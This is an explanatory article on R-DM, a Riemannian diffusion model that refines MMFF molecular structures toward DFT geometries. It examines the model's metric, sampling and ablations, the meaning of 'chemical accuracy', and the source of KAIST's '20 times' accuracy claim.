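R-DM's network builds on SchNet, a graph neural network from 2017 that treats a molecule as a set of atoms linked to their neighbours. Each atom has a list of numbers that at first describes only its element and a few properties such as formal charge. Each layer updates an atom's list using information from its neighbours, weighted according to distance. After several layers, the list reflects the atom's wider surroundings. R-DM has seven layers and uses 128 numbers per atom. A wider version for another dataset uses 256 numbers per atom and has about 2.6 million adjustable parameters, which is very small by current AI standards.

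Woo and colleagues mark covalent bonds as a special kind of link. Unbonded pairs of atoms within a cutoff distance get a neutral link, so the network still receives information about their positions.

Much of R-DM's code came from GeoDiff and from TSDiff, an earlier model from the same group. Kim, Woo and Kim (2024), in *Diffusion-based generative AI for exploring transition states from 2D molecular graphs*, used TSDiff to generate transition states, the structures at the top of the energy barrier between a reaction's starting molecules and its products. TSDiff is a conventional generative model that starts from a flat diagram of the reaction and can produce several different transition states. R-DM uses the same type of network but a different metric, noise and target.

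### Where energy comes in

The loss contains no energies or forces. Energy influences training only through the training structures and the metric, both of which Woo and colleagues chose before training began.

Training does not test whether the reference structures are energy minima of DFT. Training the network the same way on MMFF structures instead would produce a model that moves atoms to MMFF minima, and the loss could fall just as low.

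Changing a short distance between atoms usually takes more energy than changing a long one. This fact is built into the metric by hand, in the same form for every molecule, rather than learned by the network from energies.

"Energy-aware" can still mean something precise. The abstract of *Molecular relaxation by reverse diffusion with time step prediction* describes its own denoising model, MoreRed, as learning a "pseudo" potential energy surface that is simpler than the physical one. One can describe R-DM in the same way. Near a reference structure, the vector that leads back to it is the downhill slope of the function

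U(x) = ½ · L(x, x₀)²,

where L is geodesic distance and the metric also defines the slope. The function is a bowl with its lowest point at the reference structure. An ordinary denoising model learns a bowl too, but one that is round in ordinary space. R-DM's bowl is steep where the metric expects stiffness and shallow where it expects softness. It resembles the real energy surface to the extent that energy grows with the square of geodesic distance.

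The bowl's lowest point is zero for every reference structure, whether that conformer is the most stable one or lies 5 kcal/mol above it. R-DM therefore cannot compare the stability of two conformers, let alone two molecules. Its training data supplied the stable structures, and it learned to move atoms towards structures of that kind. It does not judge stability itself, although Woo Youn Kim says in KAIST's announcement, as carried by AlphaGalileo's *AI that Understands Chemical Principles*, that the AI "judged molecular stability on its own". KAIST's statement that the model takes energy into account "directly" is also inaccurate, because both routes are indirect.

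Training without energies saves a lot of quantum-chemical computation, but the method then depends on how well the metric approximates energy, and only tests with real energies can show how well it does.

### From a rough structure to a corrected one

Most diffusion models give the network the position t on the noise schedule along with the noisy input, so that it knows how much noise to expect. A structure from MMFF has no such t. Nobody added noise to it, and its error could correspond to a small amount or a large one. MoreRed addresses the problem with a second component that estimates t from the structure. Woo and colleagues remove t from the network altogether. They write the score as

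s(x, t) = f(x)/σₜ²,

so the network f depends only on the positions of the atoms, and the amount of noise appears only as a number in the denominator. The result is one fixed field of corrections, much like a field of forces.

This works because the noise in training is small. With a lot of noise, a distorted butane molecule might have started as either the stretched conformer or a bent one. A network trained on squared errors would then learn the average of the two corrections, which leads to neither conformer. The correct average would depend on the amount of noise, so the network would need t. If the noise is small enough that each distorted structure has only one plausible origin, t adds little.

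To correct a structure by flow matching, Woo and colleagues follow the equation

dx/dτ = f(x)/(1 − τ)

from τ = 0 to τ = 1. Here τ only measures progress through the run and has nothing to do with the noise schedule. Divided into N steps, with i counting from 0 to N − 1, the rule becomes

x ← x + f(x)/(N − i).

With four steps, the atoms first move by a quarter of the correction that the network predicts. The network then predicts a new correction from the updated structure, and the atoms move by a third of it. They move by half of the third correction and all of the fourth. If the network were perfect and an atom started 0.16 Å out of place, its error would shrink to 0.12, 0.08, 0.04 and 0 Å. A real network's predictions contain errors, but the later predictions are based on structures that are already better, so they can correct some of the earlier errors.

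Woo and colleagues use 128 steps, but far fewer would be enough for many purposes. The median RMSD on QM9 was 0.0335 Å with 16 steps and 0.0314 Å with 128. In another test, on distorted structures from the QM7-X dataset, they used 256 steps for R-DM and 8,196 for E-DM, which converged more slowly.

They also tried three other ways of stepping with the same trained network. The table gives the median RMSD from the DFT structures for two kinds of starting point.

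| Method | Steps | Random noise added | From MMFF structures | From structures with Riemannian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, random | 128 | Yes | 0.036 Å | 0.033 Å |
| Diffusion, deterministic | 128 | No | 0.035 Å | 0.031 Å |
| Flow matching | 128 | No | 0.032 Å | 0.030 Å |
| Fixed point | 120 | No | 0.032 Å | 0.030 Å |

The fixed-point method follows the corrections until they vanish, with no scheduled end time. It is the closest of the four to an ordinary structure optimization. The two diffusion methods begin at t = 0.03 on the noise schedule and work back to zero.

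Woo and colleagues take the close agreement as confirmation that removing t from the network works as intended. The three deterministic methods had little room to differ, though, because each multiplies the same field f(x) by a different factor that depends only on progress through the run. In the limit of very small steps, this factor changes how fast a structure moves but not the route it takes. The random method is a more informative check because its structures leave the route at every step and still end up almost as close to the target.

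### Dropping the exponential map

In principle, every step should follow a geodesic, as the noise did, which would require solving the geodesic equation 128 times for each molecule. For the QM9 results, Woo and colleagues instead added the network's vector to the atomic positions.

The two-atom molecule shows why many short straight steps can approximate a geodesic. At r = 1, the slope of q is 1.71, so a straight step meant to change q by 0.1 moves the atoms apart by 0.1/1.71 ≈ 0.058, to r ≈ 1.058. The geodesic leads to 1.062. For two carbon atoms, the difference is about 0.005 Å. If the program splits the move into ten straight steps and recomputes the slope each time, the difference falls to about a tenth.

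Using the exponential map made the model slightly more accurate, but the difference was smaller with more steps. With 16 steps, the mean distance from the DFT structure in q-coordinates was 0.0273 with the map and 0.0299 without it. With 128 steps, the distances were 0.0259 and 0.0269, and the median RMSDs differed by only 0.0001 Å. Leaving the map out made the model more than four times as fast.

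The version of R-DM behind the QM9 results uses the curved geometry almost entirely during training, to shape the noise and define the right answer. When the trained model corrects a molecule, it adds vectors to the atoms' coordinates in ordinary, flat space.

### Why it starts from an MMFF structure

*Riemannian Score-Based Generative Modelling* (De Bortoli, Mathieu and colleagues, 2022) extended generative diffusion models to curved spaces. These models start from pure noise, so they need a noising process that ends in a distribution that is easy to sample from. This is a Gaussian in flat space, and on a sphere it can be the uniform distribution, with every point equally likely.

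R-DM's metric offers no such end point. In the two-atom molecule, q falls from 1.01 at r = 1 to zero at infinite separation, so the path from r = 1 to infinity has a length of only 1.01. A geodesic that leads outwards therefore reaches infinity within a finite length and cannot continue. The theory of De Bortoli and colleagues assumes a complete space, in which this cannot happen. The small steps of R-DM's training stay far from the edge of the space, but noise strong enough to erase a molecule's shape would approach it.

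Pure noise is also an unsuitable starting point because the task is to refine one particular conformer, and the starting structure has to identify it. An MMFF structure usually does, but the MMFF minimum sometimes lies in a different basin from the DFT structure, and R-DM then has little chance of reaching the intended structure. And the network was not trained on heavily damaged structures, so its corrections to them would be unreliable.

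In the first version of their paper, Woo and colleagues say that R-DM cannot work on its own because it needs an appropriate starting structure.

### Earlier models on curved spaces

Most of the mathematics used in R-DM existed by early 2023. De Bortoli and colleagues had already generated noise with geodesic random walks, in which each step follows the geodesic defined by a random vector in the tangent space. They tested their models on data such as the locations of natural disasters on the globe. R-DM's noise is essentially one step of such a walk.

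Chen and Lipman (2023), in *Flow Matching on General Geometries*, did the same for flow matching. They train a network to reproduce the velocity of a point that travels from noise to data. On a sphere or a torus, the point can follow a geodesic with a known formula. *Riemannian Consistency Model* (2025), which builds on their method, also restricts the simple version to spaces where the exponential map and its inverse have known formulas. The space of molecular shapes under R-DM's metric lacks such formulas.

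Because geodesics on general spaces take a lot of computation, Chen and Lipman proposed replacing geodesic distance with other distances that can be computed quickly after some preparation for each space. That preparation would be awkward for molecules, since every molecule has its own space. Woo and colleagues kept geodesic distance and reduced the computation by using small distortions, the approximate target in the first stage and the stored noise in the second.

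*Torsional Diffusion for Molecular Conformer Generation* (Jing, Corso and colleagues, 2022) also used a curved space to model molecules. Its model changes only the torsion angles, the twists about bonds that can rotate, and keeps the bond lengths, bond angles and ring shapes that RDKit sets. Drug-like molecules in its data have 44 atoms on average but only about eight such angles, so the model searches a much smaller space than if it moved every atom. Because each angle returns to its start after a full circle, this space is a torus with one dimension per angle. A torus is finite, so the model can start from uniformly random angles.

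Torsional diffusion and R-DM both build on the observation that molecules are stiff in some directions and soft in others. Jing and colleagues forbid the stiff movements, while R-DM's metric allows them but penalizes them more than soft ones. Forbidding them suits a search for conformers, which differ mostly by twists around bonds, but it would not suit R-DM's task, because a model that cannot change bond angles cannot correct MMFF's errors in them.

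Jing and colleagues also went further than R-DM by training a version of their model on a molecule's energy function instead of on example structures alone. They could do this because their model can calculate exactly how probable each structure it generates is. This version was meant to generate structures in the proportions in which they would occur at a given temperature, so low-energy shapes appear more often. Jing and colleagues had used energies in training more than three years before KAIST contrasted R-DM with AI models that only imitated molecular shapes.

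## What does "chemical accuracy" mean in this result?

Chemists have long used "chemical accuracy" to mean an error within 1 kcal/mol in a calculated energy. R-DM does not calculate energies. In its tests, the term refers to the extra energy a molecule has because its atoms are slightly out of place. For small molecules, that error is much easier to keep below 1 kcal/mol.

### Where the 1 kcal/mol comes from

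The best-known statement of the target is in John Pople's Nobel lecture, *Quantum Chemical Models* (1998). *Electronic structure with direct diagonalization on a D-wave quantum annealer* explains that Pople wanted calculations to reproduce and predict data as accurately as chemists can measure them. For heats of formation, the heat absorbed or released when compounds form from their elements, that means within about 1 kcal/mol. *Combining Machine Learning and Computational Chemistry for Predictive Insights Into Chemical Systems* (2021) gives the same figure for the error bars of standard calorimetry, which measures such heats.

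Pople's own methods were only just reaching the target. His G3 method, from 1998, had a mean error of 1.02 kcal/mol for 299 energies, down from 1.48 for its predecessor G2, according to a biography from the University of St Andrews. Errors for single molecules could be much larger. G3 was off by 4 kcal/mol for silicon tetrafluoride, according to *Towards standard methods for benchmark quality ab initio thermochemistry*. Many of the experimental values used to calibrate G3 were uncertain by more than 1 kcal/mol.

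The limit also makes sense for predicting what molecules do. If two conformers differ in energy by ΔE, then, leaving entropy aside, they occur in the ratio

n₂/n₁ = exp(−ΔE/RT),

where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature RT is about 0.592 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol in ΔE changes the ratio by a factor of exp(1/0.592) ≈ 5.4. Two conformers that really occur 50:50 would come out as 84:16. Reaction rates depend on the height of the energy barrier through the same exponential, so a barrier that is 1 kcal/mol too low makes a reaction look 5.4 times too fast. An error of a full factor of ten takes 1.36 kcal/mol, as *Emerging quantum computing algorithms for quantum chemistry* (2021) calculates.

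Whether 1 kcal/mol is good enough depends on the question. In *DFT exchange*, a round-table discussion published in 2022, the quantum chemist Frank Neese remarks that for a reaction releasing 50 kcal/mol, an error of 3 kcal/mol would not change any conclusion. But an error of even half a kcal/mol matters when predicting which of two mirror-image products a reaction favours. Different crystal forms of the same compound typically differ in energy by no more than half a kcal/mol, so chemical accuracy is not enough to rank them.

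### Three errors with one name

Researchers have applied the term to at least three quantities:

- **The error of a calculated energy against experiment.** This is what Pople had in mind.
- **The error of a model's predicted energy against DFT.** Machine-learning researchers often use the term this way for models that learn to predict DFT energies.
- **The energy cost of an inaccurate structure.** This is what Woo and colleagues measure.

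Their energy error is

|ΔE| = |E(x) − E(x̂)|,

where x is the reference structure and x̂ the structure that R-DM returns. They calculate both energies with the same quantum-chemical method and keep the atoms fixed while doing so. Any error that the method makes equally for both structures cancels, however large it is.

*Combining Machine Learning and Computational Chemistry* objects to using "chemical accuracy" for agreement between two calculations. If one method reproduces another to within 1 kilojoule per mole (about a quarter of a kcal/mol) but both miss the experimental values by 20 kilojoules per mole, neither is chemically accurate. *Emerging quantum computing algorithms* similarly objects that some quantum computing researchers use the term for agreement with the exact solution of a simplified problem, and proposes "algorithmic accuracy" instead. By these definitions, R-DM's result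 is not chemical accuracy, because its reference is another calculation.

The quantity is a sensible one. Vuckovic and Burke (2020), in *Quantifying and understanding errors in molecular geometries*, proposed almost the same quantity as a general measure of structural error and called it the geometry energy offset. They chose energy for much the same reason as Woo and colleagues. A molecule has dozens of bond lengths and angles, and one method may do better on lengths and another on angles, but energy puts all of them on one scale.

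They also compared this offset with ordinary energy errors for 14 small organic molecules. The reference for both structures and energies was CCSD(T), a computationally demanding method that chemists often treat as the standard. The offset was typically about 1/80 of a method's mean error in atomization energy, the energy needed to split a molecule into separate atoms. At that ratio, a method whose atomization energies are off by 8 kcal/mol on average gives structures with an offset of only 0.1 kcal/mol. A method can therefore miss Pople's target for energies by a wide margin and still produce structures that easily meet the same limit.

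So 1 kcal/mol is a lenient limit for a small molecule's structure by the standards of quantum chemistry, but meeting it isn't trivial for a fast method. The MMFF structures that R-DM starts from typically miss it by several kcal/mol.

### Why small displacements cost so little energy

Near a minimum, the spring formula from the ethane example extends to the whole molecule:

E ≈ ½ · Σ fᵢ · (Δpᵢ)².

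Each Δpᵢ is the displacement along one pattern of atomic movement, and fᵢ is the stiffness of that pattern. The formula has no term proportional to Δpᵢ itself because the forces at a minimum are zero, so halving every displacement cuts the energy error to a quarter.

Vuckovic and Burke give convenient numbers for bonds. Stretching a bond by a fraction γ of its length costs ½ · D · γ², where D is about 1,600 kcal/mol for a single bond between atoms heavier than hydrogen. For a carbon-carbon bond of about 1.5 Å this gives:

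| Stretch | In ångströms | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.06 | 1.3 kcal/mol |
| 2% | 0.03 | 0.32 kcal/mol |
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.08 kcal/mol |
| 0.5% | 0.008 | 0.02 kcal/mol |

One such bond can be about 3.5% too long before it uses up the whole allowance of 1 kcal/mol.

However, the energy offsets from many small errors add up. Take a molecule with nine single bonds between heavier atoms and nine bonds to hydrogen, for which D is about 1,000. If every bond is 1% too long, the total is 9 × 0.08 + 9 × 0.05 ≈ 1.2 kcal/mol, which is over the 1 kcal/mol limit. A molecule five times the size with the same 1% errors would be at about 6 kcal/mol. A fixed limit per molecule therefore gets stricter as molecules grow, so a result below 1 kcal/mol for molecules with at most nine heavy atoms does not carry over to a typical drug, even if the model places each atom just as well. Vuckovic and Burke account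 for this by dividing the offset by a stiffness calculated for the whole molecule.

In their supplement, Woo and colleagues also write that a median RMSD of about 0.03 Å confirms chemical accuracy. But when the two distortions of ethane are scaled down to that RMSD, the stretch raises the energy by about 1.1 kcal/mol and the turn by about 0.03 kcal/mol. Because the same RMSD can correspond to such different energies, only the energy calculations can support the claim.

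### Which calculation supplies the reference

Woo and colleagues tested R-DM on three datasets, and only for QM9 do the reference structures and the energies come from the same method.

| Dataset | Reference structures | Energies in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| QM9 | B3LYP/6-31G(2df,p) | B3LYP/6-31G(2df,p) |
| QM7-X | DFTB3+MBD | PBE0+MBD |
| GEOM-QM9 | GFN2-xTB | PSI4 at its default settings |

B3LYP and PBE0 are functionals, the approximate formulas that DFT uses for the part of the electrons' energy that nobody can calculate exactly. 6-31G(2df,p) is the basis set, a fixed collection of mathematical functions from which the program builds the electron distribution. MBD corrects for the weak attraction between unbonded parts of a molecule. DFTB3 and GFN2-xTB are much faster approximations related to DFT, with many quantities fitted in advance. PSI4 is a quantum-chemistry program.

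The QM9 reference structure should be at the bottom of the energy surface used in the test, and in practice it is very close. *Energy refinement and analysis of structures in the QM9 database* reoptimized the QM9 structures with the same functional and basis set. Most optimizations ended within a few steps, and the energy rarely differed from the original by more than 1 kcal/mol. The exceptions may come from looser settings in some of the original calculations.

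For QM7-X, each reference structure is a minimum of DFTB3+MBD, while the energies come from PBE0+MBD, whose minimum lies somewhere slightly different. Suppose that along one direction the reference is displaced by d from the minimum of the energy surface in the test, and that the model's structure is displaced by a further e. The difference in energy is then

ΔE = ½k(d + e)² − ½kd² = ½ke² + kde.

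The new term kde changes sign with e. For a bond with a stiffness of 600 kcal/mol per square ångström, the measured error becomes:

| Model's bond length compared with the reference | Error if the reference is exact | Error if the reference is 0.01 Å too long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 Å longer | 0.03 kcal/mol | 0.09 kcal/mol |
| 0.01 Å shorter | 0.03 kcal/mol | 0.03 kcal/mol |
| 0.02 Å shorter | 0.12 kcal/mol | 0 |

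In the last column, the bond that is 0.01 Å shorter than the reference is at the true PBE0+MBD minimum but still has an error, because its energy is below the reference energy and Woo and colleagues take the absolute value. The bond that is 0.02 Å shorter has no error. When e is very small, the linear term dominates, so halving the displacement only halves the error. A perfect copy of the reference would still have zero error, so the test does measure how well R-DM reproduces DFTB3 structures. But the energy error no longer measures how far a structure's energy is above the nearest minimum.

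How much the mismatch matters depends on how similar the two methods' structures are. *Predicting molecular crystal stability to experimental accuracy* (2026) tested the same problem for pairs of crystal forms. It relaxed each form with six density functionals, then combined the structures from one functional with the energies from another. The energy difference between the two forms changed by about 0.5 kJ/mol (roughly 0.1 kcal/mol) or less. That is reassuring for mixing functionals, but DFTB3 is a cruder method, and subtracting the energies of two forms of the same compound may cancel part of the error.

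In one of the GEOM-QM9 tests, Woo and colleagues use another kind of energy error, comparing the average and lowest energies of a set of generated conformers with those of a reference set. A missing conformer can raise this error even if every generated structure is perfect, and errors of opposite sign can cancel in the average. Their claim that R-DM approaches chemical accuracy on this test is about whole sets of structures.

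### How accurate is B3LYP itself?

A model that reproduced every QM9 structure perfectly would also reproduce the errors of B3LYP, the functional used to compute those structures. *Combining Machine Learning and Computational Chemistry* gives the expected error of popular functionals such as B3LYP as 2 to 4 kcal/mol for the energy difference between two similar systems, and somewhat higher for transition states.

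In *DFT exchange*, Andreas Savin discusses B3LYP's errors on a widely used set of atomization energies. The mean error was 1 kcal/mol per atom, so the error for a whole molecule is correspondingly larger. Even per atom, only about half the molecules had errors within 1 kcal/mol, and covering 95% of them would require a limit of 3 to 5 kcal/mol.

B3LYP does much better on structures than on energies. Vuckovic and Burke found that its structures were especially good among the functionals they tested, with accurate single bonds but surprisingly inaccurate double bonds. A chemist can therefore trust a B3LYP structure more than its B3LYP energy, and often calculates a better energy for the same structure with a more computationally demanding method. For example, G4MP2, a later relative of Pople's G3, optimizes the structure with B3LYP/6-31G(2df,p), the same level of theory as QM9, then gets its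 final energy from more accurate calculations.

R-DM could replace most of that optimization, where its small energy errors would be useful. If its structure is 0.2 kcal/mol higher in energy than the fully optimized one, the more accurate method should give an energy that is too high by a similar amount. The accuracy against experiment would come from the more accurate method.

### The mean, the median and the share below the limit

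The abstract's phrase "an energy error below 1 kcal/mol" could refer to the mean error, the median error or the error for nearly every molecule. Suppose two models each correct the structures of 100 molecules. The first has an error of 0.2 kcal/mol for 90 molecules and 6 kcal/mol for the other ten. The second has an error of 0.2 kcal/mol for 60 molecules and 1.65 kcal/mol for the other 40. Both have a mean error of 0.78 kcal/mol and a median of 0.2 kcal/mol, but the first model's error is below 1 kcal/mol for 90% of the molecules and the second's for only 60%. A user who can't tolerate large errors might still prefer the second.

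Pernot and Savin (2018), in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, show that even when errors follow a bell curve, their mean absolute value doesn't determine how large most of them are. With a mean absolute error of 2 kcal/mol, the limit that contains 95% of the errors can range from 2 to 5 kcal/mol, depending on how much of the error is systematic. They recommend publishing the share of errors below a chosen limit, and the limit that contains a chosen share of errors, such as 95%.

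For structure optimization, the distribution of energy errors is likely to be lopsided. Most errors are small because they grow with the square of small displacements, but a molecule that ends up in the wrong basin can be off by several kcal/mol. A few such cases raise the mean and leave the median almost unchanged. If the median is below 1 kcal/mol, at least half the molecules meet the limit, but a mean of 0.8 kcal/mol guarantees this for only a fifth of them.

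Woo and colleagues base their claim for QM9 on the mean error, which is a harder test than the median, and also report the median and a histogram. For QM7-X, whose structures are more distorted, their main comparison uses the median because some calculations failed to converge. The median keeps a few failures from dominating the result, but it would also be the same whether the worst errors were 5 kcal/mol or 500.

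## How accurate is the model on QM9, and where does "20 times" come from?

R-DM's median energy error on QM9 is 0.177 kcal/mol and its mean error is 0.806 kcal/mol. Both are below 1 kcal/mol, the limit for "chemical accuracy" as Woo and colleagues use the term. The MMFF structures that R-DM started from had a median error of 4.215 kcal/mol, about 24 times R-DM's median. That ratio is the most likely origin of KAIST's "20 times", but KAIST's claim was about AI models, and MMFF is a classical force field.

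### The molecules and their starting structures

QM9 takes its molecules from a computer-generated list of possible ways to combine a few atoms, and many of them differ by a single atom or bond. Woo and colleagues split the collection at random and trained on about three quarters of it, so on average the training set contained about three quarters of a test molecule's close relatives. The 10,000 test molecules were therefore mostly new combinations of fragments that appeared in the training set, and a low error on this test means that R-DM works well on such combinations.

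The starting structures came from QM9M, a 2019 dataset that other researchers have used to predict DFT properties from structures that take little computing to make. Its makers relaxed each DFT structure in QM9 with MMFF, so every starting structure in the test was derived from the structure that R-DM is supposed to find.

This is less circular than it sounds. A complete MMFF relaxation reaches the same minimum of the MMFF surface from any starting point in that minimum's basin, so the DFT structure only determines which basin the relaxation starts in.

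Starting from the relaxed DFT structures does help R-DM, though, because it avoids most cases where the starting structure and the reference are different conformers. Suppose the reference is stretched butane and another program supplies a bent one. R-DM should then return an accurate bent butane, and the comparison would show an error of nearly 1 kcal/mol that has nothing to do with how well R-DM corrects structures. Avoiding such mismatches is sensible in a test of structure correction, but a chemist with a new molecule has no DFT structure to relax. The QM9 results therefore measure how well R-DM improves a given conformer, not how often a structure built from a drawing is the conformer the chemist needs.

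### The errors

Woo and colleagues ran R-DM and E-DM, their Euclidean comparison model, from the same MMFF structures.

| Structures | Energy error, mean (kcal/mol) | Energy error, median (kcal/mol) | RMSD, mean (Å) | RMSD, median (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFF (start) | 7.386 | 4.215 | 0.200 | 0.137 |
| E-DM | 1.560 | 0.816 | 0.166 | 0.091 |
| R-DM | 0.806 | 0.177 | 0.104 | 0.031 |

E-DM, the conventional baseline, also has a median below 1 kcal/mol. By that measure it reaches chemical accuracy in this test, although Woo and colleagues write in the introduction to the first version of their paper that existing denoising methods had not yet done so. R-DM is within the limit and E-DM outside it only when they are compared by the mean.

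R-DM was more accurate than E-DM and took less computing time for the correction. With 16 steps, R-DM took 0.070 seconds per molecule on 16 processor threads and reached a median RMSD of 0.034 Å. E-DM's results had stopped improving by 128 steps, which took 0.32 seconds per molecule and gave a median of 0.091 Å.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

R-DM's mean energy error is 4.6 times its median, compared with 1.8 times for the MMFF structures and 1.9 times for E-DM. R-DM corrects most molecules so well that the few remaining large errors dominate its mean.

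Woo and colleagues attribute the large errors to MMFF structures that lie in a different energy well from the DFT structure. Each MMFF relaxation starts from the DFT structure, but if that structure sits in a shallow minimum that the MMFF surface lacks, the relaxation can move it to a neighbouring well. QM9 has only one reference structure per molecule, so R-DM's result counts as wrong even if it is an excellent structure for the well in which R-DM started.

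Their results support this explanation. They also started R-DM from DFT structures distorted with Riemannian noise, which was small enough to leave most of them in their own wells:

| Starting structures | Mean RMSD at the start | Mean RMSD after R-DM | Median RMSD after R-DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemannian noise | 0.201 Å | 0.051 Å | 0.030 Å |
| MMFF | 0.200 Å | 0.105 Å | 0.032 Å |

The starting structures were equally far from the target on average, and the medians after correction are nearly the same. The mean after correction is twice as high for the MMFF starts, as one would expect if a minority of them were in the wrong well. If structures in the wrong well end up 0.5 to 1 Å from the reference, they would have to make up about 6 to 12% of the MMFF starts to account for the whole difference. This estimate is rough because R-DM may also make larger errors on MMFF structures for other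 reasons.

R-DM seldom moves a molecule to a different energy minimum. Woo and colleagues ran full DFT optimizations on 1,000 test molecules, once from the MMFF structure and once from R-DM's corrected version. In 964 cases, both optimizations led to the same final structure.

The mean overstates R-DM's error as a local optimizer, because a DFT optimization from the same bad starting structure would usually miss the reference structure too. But the mean is the better measure for a user who needs one particular conformer.

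### Twenty times what?

The table of errors allows several comparisons, with factors from 1.2 to 24.

| Comparison | Energy error, by the median | Energy error, by the mean | RMSD, by the median | RMSD, by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From MMFF to R-DM | 24 times lower | 9.2 times lower | 4.4 times lower | 1.9 times lower |
| From MMFF to E-DM | 5.2 times lower | 4.7 times lower | 1.5 times lower | 1.2 times lower |
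| From E-DM to R-DM | 4.6 times lower | 1.9 times lower | 2.9 times lower | 1.6 times lower |

Only the first row contains a factor above 20, and it compares R-DM's output with the MMFF structures R-DM starts from. MMFF was not designed to reproduce B3LYP structures to a few hundredths of an ångström.

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, may explain how a before-and-after figure became a comparison between AI models. In it, Woo and colleagues introduce the figure as a comparison of the Euclidean and Riemannian models' medians, and write that structural errors fell four to five times and the energy error more than twenty times. But in their own table, the median energy error falls from 0.816 kcal/mol with the Euclidean model to 0.177 kcal/mol with the Riemannian one, a factor of 4.6. The twentyfold drop appears only when the MMFF structures are the starting point. A reader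 who relied on that sentence would have concluded that R-DM was 20 times as accurate as a conventional AI model, which is close to what KAIST announced 14 months later. It is not known whether the press office worked from that sentence.

The supplement contains another possible source of the "20 times" figure. When R-DM refined conformers generated by ConfGF, an earlier model, the mean error in the average energy of a molecule's conformers fell from 38.479 to 1.924 kcal/mol, a factor of 20.0. Here the baseline is at least an AI model. But this too is a before-and-after comparison, since R-DM started from ConfGF's structures, and the median error fell by a factor of 6.9. KAIST did not specify in its announcement which figure it used.

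On QM9, the fair comparison with another AI model is with E-DM. R-DM's median energy error is 4.6 times lower than E-DM's, and its mean energy error is 1.9 times lower. Even this comparison shows little about how R-DM performs against "existing AI models" in general, because Woo and colleagues built E-DM themselves as a baseline to test the effect of changing the geometry.

### Why the energy error fell so much more than the RMSD

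Smaller displacements from the energy minimum are enough to explain most of the large drop in energy error. Near a minimum, energy grows with the square of the displacement, so a method that shrinks every displacement by a factor of 4.4 lowers the energy error by a factor of 4.4² ≈ 19, whatever metric it uses. The observed factor is 24. In the first version of the paper, Woo and colleagues attribute the drop to denoising in a space where distance correlates with energy.

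The same arithmetic overestimates how much R-DM reduces the energy error relative to E-DM. R-DM's median RMSD is 2.9 times lower, which squares to about 8.6, but its energy error is only 4.6 times lower. The arithmetic underestimates the improvement from MMFF to E-DM. The RMSD falls by a factor of 1.5, which squares to about 2.3, while the energy error falls by a factor of 5.2.

These are medians of different quantities and may not come from the same molecules, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that E-DM already corrects much of the error in stiff directions, such as bond lengths, but leaves many errors in soft directions, such as slightly turned groups, which move atoms considerably but raise the energy only a little. R-DM's additional improvement would then be largely in the soft directions. That is surprising, because its metric gives stiff directions more weight, but it makes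 sense if R-DM benefits mainly from its training noise, which is drawn according to the metric and so contains large soft movements.

### Which part of the geometry helps?

R-DM's training uses the metric in two places, the noise and the loss. To separate their effects, Woo and colleagues ran an ablation study with an intermediate model, R-DM*, trained with the Riemannian loss but only on structures with Euclidean noise. All three models have the same network architecture.

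| Model | Noise in training | Loss | RMSD, mean | RMSD, median | Distance in q-coordinates, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-DM | Euclidean | Euclidean | 0.166 Å | 0.091 Å | 0.0487 |
| R-DM* | Euclidean | Riemannian | 0.162 Å | 0.087 Å | 0.0286 |
| R-DM | Euclidean, then Riemannian | Riemannian | 0.104 Å | 0.031 Å | 0.0119 |

Changing the loss barely affects the RMSD. It cuts the distance in q-coordinates by about 40%, but some improvement there is expected because the Riemannian loss penalizes that distance. The large drop in RMSD comes in the second stage of training, which uses Riemannian noise. The energies also suggest that the noise matters most.

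Bond information contributes much less to R-DM's accuracy. Without it, R-DM's median RMSD is still far below the 0.091 Å of E-DM, which uses bond information. Woo and colleagues infer that the geometric side of the method improves accuracy more than bond information does. The result clearly supports this, at least if "the geometric side" means everything that distinguishes R-DM from E-DM.

They also conclude that both the Riemannian loss and the Riemannian noise are necessary for the best performance. The table supports this for the noise, but showing it for the loss would require a model with Riemannian noise and a Euclidean loss, which the ablation doesn't include. The ablation also gives no energy errors for R-DM*, although the main claim is based on energy.

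R-DM may also have trained for longer than R-DM*, if its second stage came on top of the training that R-DM* received. Extra training alone seems unlikely to cut the median RMSD to about a third, but in a fair comparison R-DM* would also have had a second stage of the same length, with Euclidean noise.

### An unequal range of noise

A more serious problem is that the two models were trained on different amounts of noise. R-DM used only the first 30% of the 5,000-step noise schedule in its Euclidean stage and the first 3% in its Riemannian stage, while E-DM used the full schedule.

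How much difference this makes depends on how the noise grows. The supplement to *Riemannian Denoising Score Matching for Molecular Structure Optimization with Chemical Accuracy* describes a schedule of numbers β that rise along an S-shaped curve from 0.0000001 to 0.002. In GeoDiff, from which much of R-DM's code comes, such a schedule determines the noise through

σₜ² = 1/αₜ − 1, with αₜ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − βₜ).

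Here σₜ is the typical shift of an atom along each axis at step t. If Woo and colleagues kept this formula, Euclidean noise grows as follows:

| Step | Typical shift along each axis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.08 Å | About the median distance of an MMFF structure from its DFT structure |
| 1,500 | 0.27 Å | End of the range for R-DM's Euclidean stage |
| 2,500 | 0.9 Å | More than half the length of a carbon-carbon bond |
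| 5,000 | 12 Å | End of the range for E-DM |

An atom that has moved 12 Å along each axis is far outside a QM9 molecule, so nothing remains of the original shape at the noisiest end of the schedule. A generative model needs to train on such structures because it builds molecules from pure noise, but they are useless for correcting MMFF structures. Nearly nine tenths of E-DM's schedule lies beyond the noise level of a typical MMFF structure. The loss gives the noisiest examples less weight, but they still take up most of the training. The same small network also has to handle both slight distortions and scattered atoms, with no input for the amount of noise.

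A good control would be a Euclidean model trained on no more noise than MMFF structures contain, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 supplement reports one. Part of R-DM's advantage over E-DM could therefore come from a sensible choice of noise level rather than from Riemannian geometry.

R-DM* comes closest to filling the gap. If it is R-DM after the first stage, as its description suggests, it trained on Euclidean noise up to step 1,500, and about 40% of its schedule lies at or below the level of a typical MMFF structure. It therefore saw many relevant examples and none with scattered atoms. Yet removing the top 70% of the schedule and changing the loss together lowered the median RMSD only slightly, from E-DM's 0.091 Å to 0.087 Å. The extreme noise was therefore not what limited E-DM's accuracy, unless the Riemannian loss made the RMSD worse and hid a benefit from the narrower range.

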